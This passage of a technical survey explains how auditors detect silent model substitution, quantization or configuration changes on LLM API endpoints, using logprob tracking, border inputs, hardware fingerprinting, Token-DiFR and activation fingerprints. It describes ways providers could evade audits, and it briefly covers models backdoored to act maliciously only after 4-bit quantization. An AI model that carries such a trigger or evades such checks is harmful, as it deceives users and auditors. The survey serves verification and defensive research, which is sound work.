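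If an API returned a logprob for every token in the vocabulary, an auditor could check the model's last layer without relying on exact values. The last layer of Llama-3-8B turns 4,096 activations into 128,256 logits, so every list of logits it produces lies in a 4,096-dimensional subspace. An auditor who collects enough lists can reconstruct this subspace and compare it with the reference model's. Small rounding errors should have little effect, but the check could miss quantization that doesn't change the last layer. Cai and colleagues call the check impractical because no well-known provider returns full logprobs.

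The auditor also has to trust the logprobs that the provider sends. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognize likely audit queries and return genuine logprobs only for those. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes an audit procedure that relies less on the provider's logprobs. It takes the probabilities from a trusted reference, sends each provider the same prompt many times, and compares the counts of its answers with those probabilities. If a provider returns logprobs, the procedure uses them only as an auxiliary check.

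### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues mainly compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. In their method, *logprob tracking*, the auditor sends the prompt "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs of the top candidates. She sends this request $N$ times, and another $N$ times later.

A token near the bottom of the list may be missing from some responses. The auditor then fills in the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing token can't have a higher one. Next, she averages each token's logprob over the $N$ requests in each period, which gives $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ for token $i$. With $n$ tokens in total, the test statistic is

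$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

In the three-token example, the differences are 0.03, 0.07 and 0.07, so $S$ is about 0.06. Averaging reduces the noise between requests but doesn't remove it, so $S$ is above zero even if nothing has changed. The auditor runs a permutation test to judge whether $S$ is unusually large, shuffling the $2N$ responses between the two periods.

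Any constant difference between the endpoint and a reference deployment cancels out, because it affects both periods equally. The auditor doesn't need the weights or any knowledge of the provider's GPU or chat template, so the method also works for closed models. But it can't detect a substitution that began before her first request.

#### Controlled tests

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange from five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning (further training), by setting some of the weights to zero, or by adding random noise to the weights. The tests compared ten responses per prompt from the original with ten from the altered version:

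| Test | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so logprob tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is that it costs less. Logprob tracking is clearly more accurate than model equality testing, which uses only text.

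It could detect one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. It also reached an AUC of 0.9 with only 0.1% of the weights missing, whereas the algebra questions required about 6% and model equality testing required half. All three tests had difficulty detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

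These results cover only one kind of honest variation. Chauvin and colleagues mixed their test prompts with random requests to imitate a busy server, but they ran everything in vLLM on H100s. The AUC therefore doesn't show how well the test would distinguish a change of model from a change of GPU or serving program. Switching to 4-bit weights presumably changes the logprobs more than one small training step does, but the TinyChange benchmark has no quantized models to test this.

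#### Monitoring 189 endpoints

The hourly monitoring mentioned earlier lasted more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses from ten providers. Each hour, Chauvin and colleagues computed $S$ from two adjacent windows of 24 responses each. Each window covered a full day, so the daily traffic cycle affected both about equally.

The monitoring raised an alarm only if $S$ exceeded both 1.0 and the threshold of 12 standard deviations. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. These requirements made the monitoring much less sensitive than the controlled tests. It would not have raised an alarm for the three-token example, and probably not for a single step of fine-tuning either.

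Even so, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Two of the 37 were on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, although customers might expect a model with published weights to be especially stable. Rates varied widely among providers. Fireworks had nine changes in a combined 4.1 years of tracking, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 years.

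Chauvin and colleagues had no independent record of what the providers did. On one Chutes endpoint, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. On a Crusoe endpoint for DeepSeek-R1, a different token became the most likely.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about changes they had suspected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

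Providers can also make this monitoring more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

### Border inputs

An auditor can get similar sensitivity from text alone by choosing the right prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

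It works best at low temperatures. If only two tokens matter and the gap between their logits is $g$, the software picks the higher-scoring one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

The table shows what happens to $p$ when a small change to the model increases the gap by 0.02:

| Temperature | Tied tokens (gap from 0 to 0.02) | Clear favorite (gap from 1 to 1.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.5% | 73.1% to 73.5% |
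| 0.1 | 50% to 55% | over 99.99% both times |
| 0.01 | 50% to 88% | 100% both times, to many decimals |

Chauvin and colleagues measure detectability by the squared change in probability, divided by the variance of a single draw. For two tokens and a small change $\delta$ in the gap, their general formula reduces to

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

As the temperature approaches zero, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter for a tie, so the ratio grows without limit. With a clear favorite, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues call this difference a *phase transition*. The number of answers an auditor needs is inversely proportional to the ratio. For a change of 0.02 at a tied position, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces the 40,000 answers calculated earlier to 400.

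#### Why ties exist

If logits could take any value, two of them would almost never be exactly equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they found to limited precision and nondeterministic inference. Rounding can make two logits exactly equal, but most software breaks such ties by a fixed rule, so answers vary at temperature 0 mainly because of numerical noise.

This noise has nearly the same effect as a low temperature. In the normal model used earlier, the better token wins with probability $\Phi(g/\sigma)$, a curve that closely resembles the one for $p$ above. The BF16 noise of 0.084 that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured corresponds to a temperature of about 0.05. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.02 would then raise the probability from 50% to about 59%. The noise that reveals the ties therefore also limits real sensitivity, because it blurs small changes in the gap.

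#### How the test works

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose first output token varies. A prompt whose top two tokens are exactly tied passes this check 75% of the time. She then sends each chosen prompt 50 more times and records how often each token appears. In later checks, she sends five border inputs three times each and averages the total variation distance between the old and new answers over the five prompts.

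When the model changes, many ties break, and those prompts settle on one token each. Three answers from one prompt are too few to detect this reliably, because a tied prompt gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. But if the answers are independent, all five prompts do so in only about one in 1,000 checks of an unchanged model.

In experiments with nine open models, between 0.5% and 6% of the prompts were border inputs. On altered versions of these models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly monitoring that cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.61 at about the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

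### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then searched 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts and on 76% with 2,000, or 78% if they included endpoints that had to generate some reasoning first. They chose mostly the cheapest endpoints for each model and provider, so the results are weaker evidence about expensive models. Two endpoints hid their reasoning, so their first token wasn't visible.

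The frequency of border inputs depends on the server as well as the model. DeepSeek's own endpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2 had none among 2,000 prompts, while several other providers of the same model had dozens. In an earlier search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens on Anthropic's API but none on Amazon's, after about 5,000 prompts.

Different endpoints for one model don't share many border inputs either. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, it had 2.4 times the odds of other prompts of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model, and 1.07 times the odds on an endpoint for a different model. If 2% of prompts are normally border inputs, the same-model figure raises the probability only to about 5%. The overlap is small partly because three answers don't reveal every tie, but different precisions and kernels probably matter too. An auditor therefore can't find border inputs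 on her reference deployment and expect an honest provider to reproduce them.

The continuous monitoring used an earlier list of 93 endpoints, of which 53 had border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues checked these once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more, and they found changes in eight endpoints.

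Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Together announced the redirect, so it isn't a substitution in the sense used here. Chauvin still calls it silent in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, and a customer who didn't read the changelog would have had no reason to expect it.

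Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, so Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two companies may have made a similar swap. This is speculative, since one company's changelog is weak evidence of what another company did.

### What if endpoints became deterministic?

If an endpoint always gave the same answer to the same prompt at temperature 0, the search for border inputs would find nothing. Some of the endpoints where the search failed may already do this, although a server that stores and reuses complete answers would look the same.

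The auditor could still search at a slightly higher temperature, where random sampling would reveal the near ties. In the searches on commercial endpoints, raising the temperature increased the number of endpoints with border inputs. But a higher temperature also lets in prompts with a larger gap between the top tokens, and these prompts are less sensitive to small changes.

Determinism would also make simpler tests possible. The auditor could save one answer to each of many prompts and check later whether the endpoint still gives the same ones. If the endpoint returned logprobs, even a difference in the last digit would show that something had changed, with no need for averages or a permutation test. An endpoint with several kinds of GPU could still give different answers to the same prompt, each repeatable on its own hardware. Even a repeatable endpoint would give new numbers after a kernel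 update, so a mismatch alone wouldn't show whether the model or the software had changed.

### Reading the hardware from the numbers

Researchers used border inputs to identify hardware before anyone used them to monitor language models. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to Schlögl and colleagues. In 2021, Schlögl's team made images that lay on an image classifier's boundary between two categories. The label could then depend on the processor, so the team could use the labels to distinguish four processor models.

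Zhang and colleagues wanted to let a customer who pays for an H100 check that she isn't getting a cheaper GPU. They adjusted images in tiny steps until two GPUs labeled them differently. This worked for an RTX 8000 and an H100, but not for an RTX 8000 and an RTX 2080 Ti, which are too similar. It didn't work well for language models, because text can't be changed in such tiny steps.

For language models, they used logits instead. They asked a model for random words, split each returned logit into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a classifier on the resulting patterns. The test covered all 18 combinations of three GPU types, two number formats and three attention kernels. The classifier identified the right combination 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 100% for the nine BF16 combinations and about 68% for the nine FP16 ones.

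However, the classifier had to be trained on the same model it was tested on, and the batch size had to match. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on some models and tested it on others, its average accuracy at identifying the number format ranged from 23% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing.

In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) achieved something similar with text alone. For example, when they asked the same Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the probability of "yes" was 38% in SGLang on an A100, 50% in SGLang on an H100 with a different attention kernel, and 56% in TensorRT-LLM, another serving program, on an H100. They combined thousands of such yes/no questions with prompts that test long contexts, rare tokens and repetition.

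At temperature 0, Wimbauer and colleagues' classifiers identified the serving program, attention kernel and GPU perfectly for all three models tested, with as few as 113 prompts. But the classifiers had seen all 30 setups during training, so they only had to recognize known patterns. When the temperature was above 0 and differed from the one used in training, average accuracy fell to between 30% and 49%, depending on the component and the temperatures. The researchers also assume that the model and system prompt are known.

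### Did the model change or the machine?

Hardware identification works because different machines leave measurable traces in a model's output. For an auditor who wants to check the model, these traces are a source of confusion. Guo and colleagues write the difference between two runs' logits as

$$\ell^{(A)} - \ell^{(B)} = \Delta_{\text{model}} + \Delta_{\text{prec}}$$

The first term comes from changed weights and the second from numerical noise, but the auditor sees only their sum. Zhang and colleagues know which model is running, so they can attribute the difference to the machine. An auditor could attribute it to the model if she knew the machine, but with a commercial endpoint she usually knows neither for certain.

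Repeating the same prompt doesn't separate the two terms, because averaging preserves a constant shift from a new GPU or kernel.

The size of the change helps somewhat in identifying its cause. Cooper and colleagues measured a typical shift of 0.06 between GPU types, so a GPU change alone would rarely raise $S$ above 1.0, the minimum for an alarm in the monitoring of 189 endpoints, though it might for a mixture-of-experts model. A new system prompt, a different chat template or a serving fault could easily raise $S$ above 1.0 even if the weights stayed the same.

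Border inputs provide weaker evidence because they react to small shifts. With the BF16 noise described earlier, a shift of 0.06 would make a tied prompt return one of its tokens 76% of the time instead of 50%, and a shift of 0.2 would raise this to 99%. A hardware change that causes somewhat larger shifts than usual could therefore look much like a new model.

Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that their tests don't identify what caused a change, but argue that any systematic change can affect research and applications that depend on the endpoint, so providers should disclose it regardless. They see logprob tracking as a cheap first check that can trigger a more thorough investigation. In his post, Chauvin adds that small changes are fine as long as customers learn about them and can check that their own uses still work.

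This answer suits a researcher who needs reproducible results, because an unannounced kernel update can spoil an experiment just as a new model can. It is less satisfying for an auditor who suspects substitution, because only a change of model means that the customer isn't getting the model she pays for. If the provider published the dates of its hardware and software updates, an alarm on any other day would be stronger evidence that the model had changed. But a dishonest provider could get around this by announcing a routine update on the day it switched models.

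## What changes when the provider shares seeds or activations?

If the provider lets the auditor choose the random seed, she can repeat its random draws and predict almost every token of an honest answer. A few hundred tokens are then usually enough to detect 4-bit weights. If the provider also sends a few bytes of its activations, two tokens can be enough. Numerical noise remains in both cases, so a legitimate difference in hardware or software can still hide a small change to the model or look like one.

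### Repeating the provider's draw

Karvonen and colleagues call their seed-based method *Token-DiFR*, short for divergence from reference. It applies to providers that sample with the Gumbel method described at the beginning, which picks the token with the largest $\ell_i + T z_i$. The seed fixes the random numbers $z_i$. The auditor runs the returned text through her reference deployment in a single pass, adds the same random numbers to the reference's logits, and finds the token $\hat t$ that she would have picked. If the endpoint returned token $t^*$, its score is

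$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T z_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T z_{t^*})$$

The score is 0 if the two tokens match and positive if they don't. In the earlier example with three tokens and a temperature of 1, suppose the seed gives these random numbers:

| Token | Reference logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 4 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The auditor expects A. If the endpoint returns B, the score is 0.1, and numerical noise could easily have caused the mismatch. For instance, if the provider's logits for A and B are 4.94 and 4.06, its totals are 5.14 and 5.16, so it picks B. If the endpoint returns C, the score is 3.3, which is too large to come from ordinary rounding. Without the seed, she could learn very little from seeing B, because an honest endpoint returns it 27% of the time.

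A cheaper model might also return B here, and the score would again be 0.1. One token is rarely enough to tell which model is running, so the auditor averages scores over many tokens.

Sharing the seed removes the sampling randomness that otherwise hides small changes. Earlier, the auditor needed about 40,000 draws to notice that a token's probability had moved from 50% to 50.5%. With a shared seed, the endpoint and the reference pick different tokens in 0.5% of draws, so she would see a mismatch about once in 200. But noise from an honest provider's nondeterministic inference causes mismatches just as often if it shifts the probability by the same amount.

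The score is infinite if the auditor's own top-k or top-p cutoff has removed the returned token. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap all scores, which also limits the influence of rare, very large honest deviations. In their tests, a well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. A cap at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores generally worked well for detecting quantization, but a much higher cap was better for detecting rare sampling bugs.

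All this assumes that the provider and the auditor use the random numbers in the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that when top-p leaves only one candidate token, the serving program Ollama selects it without drawing a random number. If the auditor's software draws one, the provider and auditor will use different random numbers for later tokens, and an honest provider would look as if it had used the wrong seed.

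### How many tokens does the auditor need?

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each model, they ran 2,000 chat prompts in each of nine configurations, generating up to 512 tokens per prompt. They report about a million tokens per configuration, but their tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

The reference ran in vLLM on one H200 GPU, with BF16 weights, a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50. The honest variants used four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or Hugging Face's software on one H200. For the Hugging Face runs, the researchers copied vLLM's sampling procedure, so only the computation of the logits differed. The four misconfigurations were an FP8 key-value cache, 4-bit weights, a temperature of 1.1, and a wrong seed.

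For the two 8B models, all honest setups returned the auditor's expected token about 99% of the time. The rate was 92% with 4-bit weights and 76% to 79% even with the wrong seed, because at most positions one token is so likely that the random numbers hardly matter. Since most tokens from a quantized model are what the original would have produced, the auditor has to rely on the rest for evidence.

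The paper's main result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. This is the ordinary AUC, which includes thresholds with many false alarms. The stricter measure, "AUC at 1% false-positive rate", covers only the part of the ROC curve with a false-positive rate of 1% or less. Its published values fit a standard rescaling on which guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On this scale, detection of 4-bit weights at 300 tokens scores 0.977 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

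These values are easier to interpret after converting them back to power. The table gives the average power over all false-positive rates up to 1%, with the honest vLLM setups pooled:

| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 59% | 8% | under 1% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 18% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
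| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

An auditor can detect 4-bit weights about 95% of the time from just 300 tokens, with few false alarms, so she could check a single long answer. This is far better than any of the text-only tests. Detecting an FP8 cache takes thousands of tokens, so she would have to combine many answers. If the provider used the FP8 cache for only a tenth of its requests, she would again need roughly 100 times as much data.

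For the 8B models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all four misconfigurations, and pooling the honest setups made almost no difference.

An auditor without the seed can use the average surprisal of the returned tokens, which Karvonen and colleagues call cross-entropy. This measure needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect quantization, and a dishonest provider can manipulate it by changing the temperature. For Qwen3-8B, 4-bit weights raised the average from 0.38 to 0.40, but lowering the temperature to 0.89 reduced it to 0.37, close to the honest value of 0.38. The lower temperature slightly raised the Token-DiFR average, from 0.05 to 0.06, because it causes mismatches of its own.

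### How honest hardware hides a change

The column of zeros for a temperature of 1.1 is the most important result for an auditor who doesn't know the provider's hardware. The same test detected the temperature change when the provider and auditor used identical H200 setups.

The raw scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B show why a mixed pool hides it. The average scores in the paper's tables leave out tokens that the auditor's cutoffs had removed, but the detection test counts them at the cap. The last column below adds them back with an illustrative cap of 5:

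| Setup | Honest? | Matching tokens | Average score | Removed by cutoffs | Average with these at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM | Yes | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| Four H200s or four A100s, vLLM | Yes | 98% | 0.00 | 0.11–0.12% | 0.01 |
| One A100, vLLM | Yes | 97% | 0.02 | 0.11% | 0.03 |
| One H200, Hugging Face | Yes | 95% | 0.06 | 0.24% | 0.07 |
| Temperature 1.1 | No | 99% | 0.00 | 0.40% | 0.02 |
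| FP8 cache | No | 96% | 0.02 | 0.40% | 0.04 |
| 4-bit weights | No | 93% | 0.05 | 1.14% | 0.11 |

An endpoint with the wrong temperature matches more tokens than an honest A100 does. Its corrected average of 0.02 is above that of most honest setups but below the A100's 0.03, so a threshold that rarely flags the A100 can't catch the wrong temperature. This fits the ordinary AUC for the temperature change, which reaches 0.77 at 10,000 tokens, close to the 0.75 that would result if the wrong temperature always scored above three of the four honest vLLM setups and below the single A100.

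The correction also explains how the test can distinguish the FP8 cache from the honest A100, even though the two had the same average score in the earlier comparison. The FP8 cache produces nearly four times as many tokens that the reference's cutoffs exclude.

If the pool also includes the Hugging Face runs, the threshold has to rise above 0.07. Karvonen and colleagues found that the FP8 cache then became hard to detect too, while 4-bit weights remained easy to detect.

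Cross-entropy does detect the temperature change, rising to an average of 0.29 from the 0.27 seen in all honest setups, including Hugging Face. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend running several scores side by side. They also suggest a version of Token-DiFR that looks only at the largest deviations. This version restored detection of a rare sampling bug, but they don't report the same result for the temperature change.

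The name of the GPU doesn't predict how far an honest endpoint will deviate. Four A100s came closer to the H200 reference than one A100 did. The number of GPUs affects which kernels the software uses, and this may matter more here than the chip.

#### Why this model is so sensitive

Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model's architecture or the software caused the large differences. Research on training suggests that expert routing causes much of the difference. Developers who train models with reinforcement learning often generate text with one program and compute the updates with another, so they also need the two programs to agree.

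*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) compared SGLang and Megatron, two programs that can run the same model, on about 20 million tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, a measure of how far apart they are, was 0.0015 for this model and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts.

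They then recorded which experts SGLang used and forced Megatron to use the same ones. The larger model's divergence fell by half, to 0.00075, almost the level of the smaller model, and only a tenth as many tokens had very large disagreements. Differences in routing therefore account for most of the extra disagreement between those two programs, and probably for much of it between vLLM and Hugging Face.

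In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the two programs' logits differed by small, bounded amounts in a model without experts, as expected from BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were just as small, but a few were very large. These large differences became more common as the programs routed tokens to different experts in more layers.

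The DiFR scores have the same pattern. One in 1,000 honest tokens from the single A100 scored above 4.0, while the same fraction of tokens from the 4-bit weights scored above 3.1, even though the 4-bit weights changed more tokens overall. An auditor searching for individual extreme tokens would therefore find higher scores on the honest machine, at least among tokens that remain after the cutoffs.

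An auditor could try to remove this noise by asking the provider which experts it used and replaying them. Ma and colleagues tested replay only for training, where one party controls both programs. In an audit, a dishonest provider could report whichever experts made its answer look most plausible.

#### Classifiers that learn the hardware

An appendix to the DiFR paper reports that the honest pool contained several hardware setups, while each misconfigured endpoint ran on only one. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups partly by hardware. Cross-entropy doesn't use the seed, so it should detect a wrong seed no better than chance, but its detection rate was slightly higher.

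Karvonen and colleagues call these effects minor, which is fair at low false-positive rates. But the effect on ordinary AUC is much larger in their test of activation fingerprints. These fingerprints also don't depend on the seed once the text is fixed, so the AUC for detecting a wrong seed should be 0.5, but it was between 0.85 and 0.87.

A classifier would get this result if it had learned to identify the machine. The wrong-seed run used the same setup as one of the four honest vLLM configurations. If the classifier could always distinguish that setup from the other three and did no better than chance within it, the AUC would be (3 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875. The average power was only about 2% at false-positive rates up to 1%, which is consistent with this explanation.

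A reader could easily mistake such an AUC for a real detection. Wimbauer and colleagues could identify GPUs and kernels from text alone, and a classifier that sees activations has even more information for doing so. An experimenter can guard against this mistake by running the honest and altered models on the same range of machines, or by including a change that the test can't detect, such as the wrong seed here.

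### Is it fair to leave out an honest engine?

The main results for Qwen3-30B-A3B leave the Hugging Face runs out of the honest pool because those runs deviated as much as runs with an FP8 cache. The case for excluding them is that an auditor checks an endpoint against a specification, which can include the software. If customers consider an FP8 cache too large a change, it is reasonable to reject a software change with an equally large effect. Accepting Hugging Face would also let any provider use an FP8 cache unnoticed.

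The Hugging Face runs arguably should not have been excluded, because they used the advertised weights at the advertised precision. A provider who served the model this way would be honest by any ordinary standard, but a test sensitive enough to detect an FP8 cache would almost certainly flag that provider. The researchers also excluded the runs after seeing their scores, and did so based on those scores. Choosing the pool this way will make any test look more reliable than it would be with providers whose software the auditor hasn't seen.

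They also didn't apply the standard consistently. They point to the high percentiles of the Hugging Face scores, but they kept the single A100 in the pool even though it also exceeds the FP8 cache at those percentiles. The A100's 99th percentile is 0.61, compared with 0.52 for the cache, and its 99.9th percentile is 4.0, compared with 1.8.

The paper reports results with and without Hugging Face, so readers can see the effect of the exclusion. An auditor can defend the same exclusion if she announces the accepted software before the test and treats a flag as a departure from that specification, but not if she then accuses the provider of serving another model.

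Precision raises the same issue. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* applied Token-DiFR to attacks in which a model behaves normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. With a full-precision reference, the test also flagged harmless 4-bit models. Comparing each model with a harmless baseline at the same precision eliminated these false alarms, and the test still caught every malicious model tested. An auditor of an endpoint that openly lists 4-bit weights should likewise use a 4-bit reference.

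### Comparing activations

Quantizing a model shifts its activations even when the next token stays the same, so comparing activations always reveals a difference that comparing tokens would reveal only when the chosen token changes.

In *Activation-DiFR*, the provider and the auditor use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$, which has far fewer rows than the model has activations. This seed has nothing to do with sampling. For each token they want to check, the provider multiplies its activations $a$ by the matrix and sends the result. The auditor does the same with the activations $\hat a$ from her reference and computes the distance

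$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$$

In a small example with four activations, the matrix could have the single row (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the reference's activations are (2, 1, 3, 0), the fingerprint is 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 2. An honest provider with slight noise might have (2.01, 1, 3, 0.01), which gives 2.01. A quantized model might have (2.1, 0.8, 3.1, 0.1), which gives 2.25. Each number in a fingerprint mixes all the activations, so a change in any of them can affect it. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that, with enough rows, such random mixtures roughly preserve the distances between sets of activations.

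For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an average power of 97% at false-positive rates up to 1%. Detecting an FP8 cache took sixteen tokens, compared with several thousand for Token-DiFR. An auditor could therefore check short answers individually, which would help catch a provider that substitutes the model on only a few requests.

*TOPLOC*, an older method, sends only the 128 largest activations from the last layer and their positions, stored as a polynomial to save space. A straight line such as $y = 2x + 1$ passes through the points (1, 3) and (2, 5), so the numbers 2 and 1 are enough to store two positions and two values. In the same way, a polynomial with 128 coefficients can store 128 positions and values. TOPLOC needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while the full activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take about 262,000 bytes.

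The auditor computes her own activations and checks how closely they match the stored ones. The original TOPLOC uses the same threshold for every model, and Karvonen and colleagues say this misses minor changes such as quantization. In their comparison, they fitted a separate threshold for each case.

#### The cost of mismatched hardware

To measure how much data the provider has to send, Karvonen and colleagues varied the size of the fingerprint and how many tokens had one. The table gives the smallest average number of bytes per token needed to detect an FP8 cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The auditor always used an H200, and the AUC is the strict version, which covers only false-positive rates up to 1%.

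| Required AUC | Activation-DiFR, provider on H200 | Activation-DiFR, provider on A100 | TOPLOC, provider on H200 | TOPLOC, provider on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.156 | 1.438 | 0.312 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 | 2 | 0.438 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.281 | 7.25 | 0.562 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 | 30 | 0.75 | 54 |

To reach an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needs 7.25 bytes per token when the auditor's GPU differs from the provider's, 26 times the 0.281 bytes it needs when they match. For 0.9999, it needs 80 times as much data. Even 30 bytes per token is little data for a modern network, so the method remains practical. The auditor can also avoid sending the extra data by using the same type of GPU as the provider. *EigenAI* (2026), a system that checks answers by exact replay, proposes a separate pool of verifiers for each GPU type to avoid such mismatches.

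Matching the hardware works only if the provider tells the truth about it, or if the auditor tries several references and accepts the best match. The table also covers only two GPU types running the same serving program. A provider with its own software might need much larger fingerprints.

#### What fingerprints don't prove

A fingerprint shows that someone ran the text through the advertised model, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate an answer with a small model, run the finished answer through the advertised model once, and send valid fingerprints.

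Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost the provider as much as honest service. But scoring a finished text is much faster than generating it, so the provider could still save money if the small model is cheap enough, although it would need to keep the large model in memory. Combining fingerprints with Token-DiFR detects the substitution, because the small model's tokens wouldn't match the shared random draws.

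Prime Intellect, a company that runs models on computers contributed by many participants, made a similar addition to TOPLOC. The company's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) acknowledges that the original version couldn't detect a participant who fed in arbitrary text. The second version uses reproducible Gumbel noise so that verifiers can also check the sampling.

Prime Intellect then used the check in a run that generated four million answers on 1,253 GPUs, from consumer cards to H200s. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 false positives, a rate of 0.000925%, and that checking an answer took about 25 times less compute than generating it again. This is good evidence that a check can tolerate mixed hardware on a large scale. But a very tolerant threshold would also produce few false positives. Because the company doesn't report how many cheaters the check caught or would have caught, the result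 isn't evidence that the check detects cheating.

Prime Intellect also has more control than an ordinary customer because it assigns the work, can specify the software, and can withhold payment. In an earlier project, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), participants didn't know which answers the verifiers would check, so they had a reason to be honest every time.

### What the provider has to supply

| Check | Needed from the provider | What can escape it |
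|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR at temperature 0 | Only ordinary text | Substitution at other temperatures |
| Token-DiFR with a shared seed | A seed setting and its exact sampling method | Changes smaller than honest hardware differences |
| Activation-DiFR or TOPLOC | Modified serving software and a few bytes per token | Text that another model wrote |

All three methods need the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use them on a closed model. The developer can still use them to check its own servers, or those of a cloud company that runs the model for it.

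For a shared seed to be useful, a provider with its own sampling code has to publish that code or adopt a standard version. Karvonen and colleagues recommend a common standard and note that the core of a sampler is usually only a few dozen lines of code.

Many providers also use *speculative decoding*, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. It often makes generation two to three times faster without changing the distribution of answers, but it uses random numbers differently, so the provider would have to record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement, or an extra token at the end. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check for one version of this method but haven't tested it.

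#### Spot checks at temperature 0

With greedy decoding, the auditor needs no seed and measures how far each returned token falls below the reference model's top choice. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five commercial Llama 3.1 8B endpoints this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. For comparison, they ran their own copies with BF16 weights, FP8 weights, an FP8 cache and 4-bit weights.

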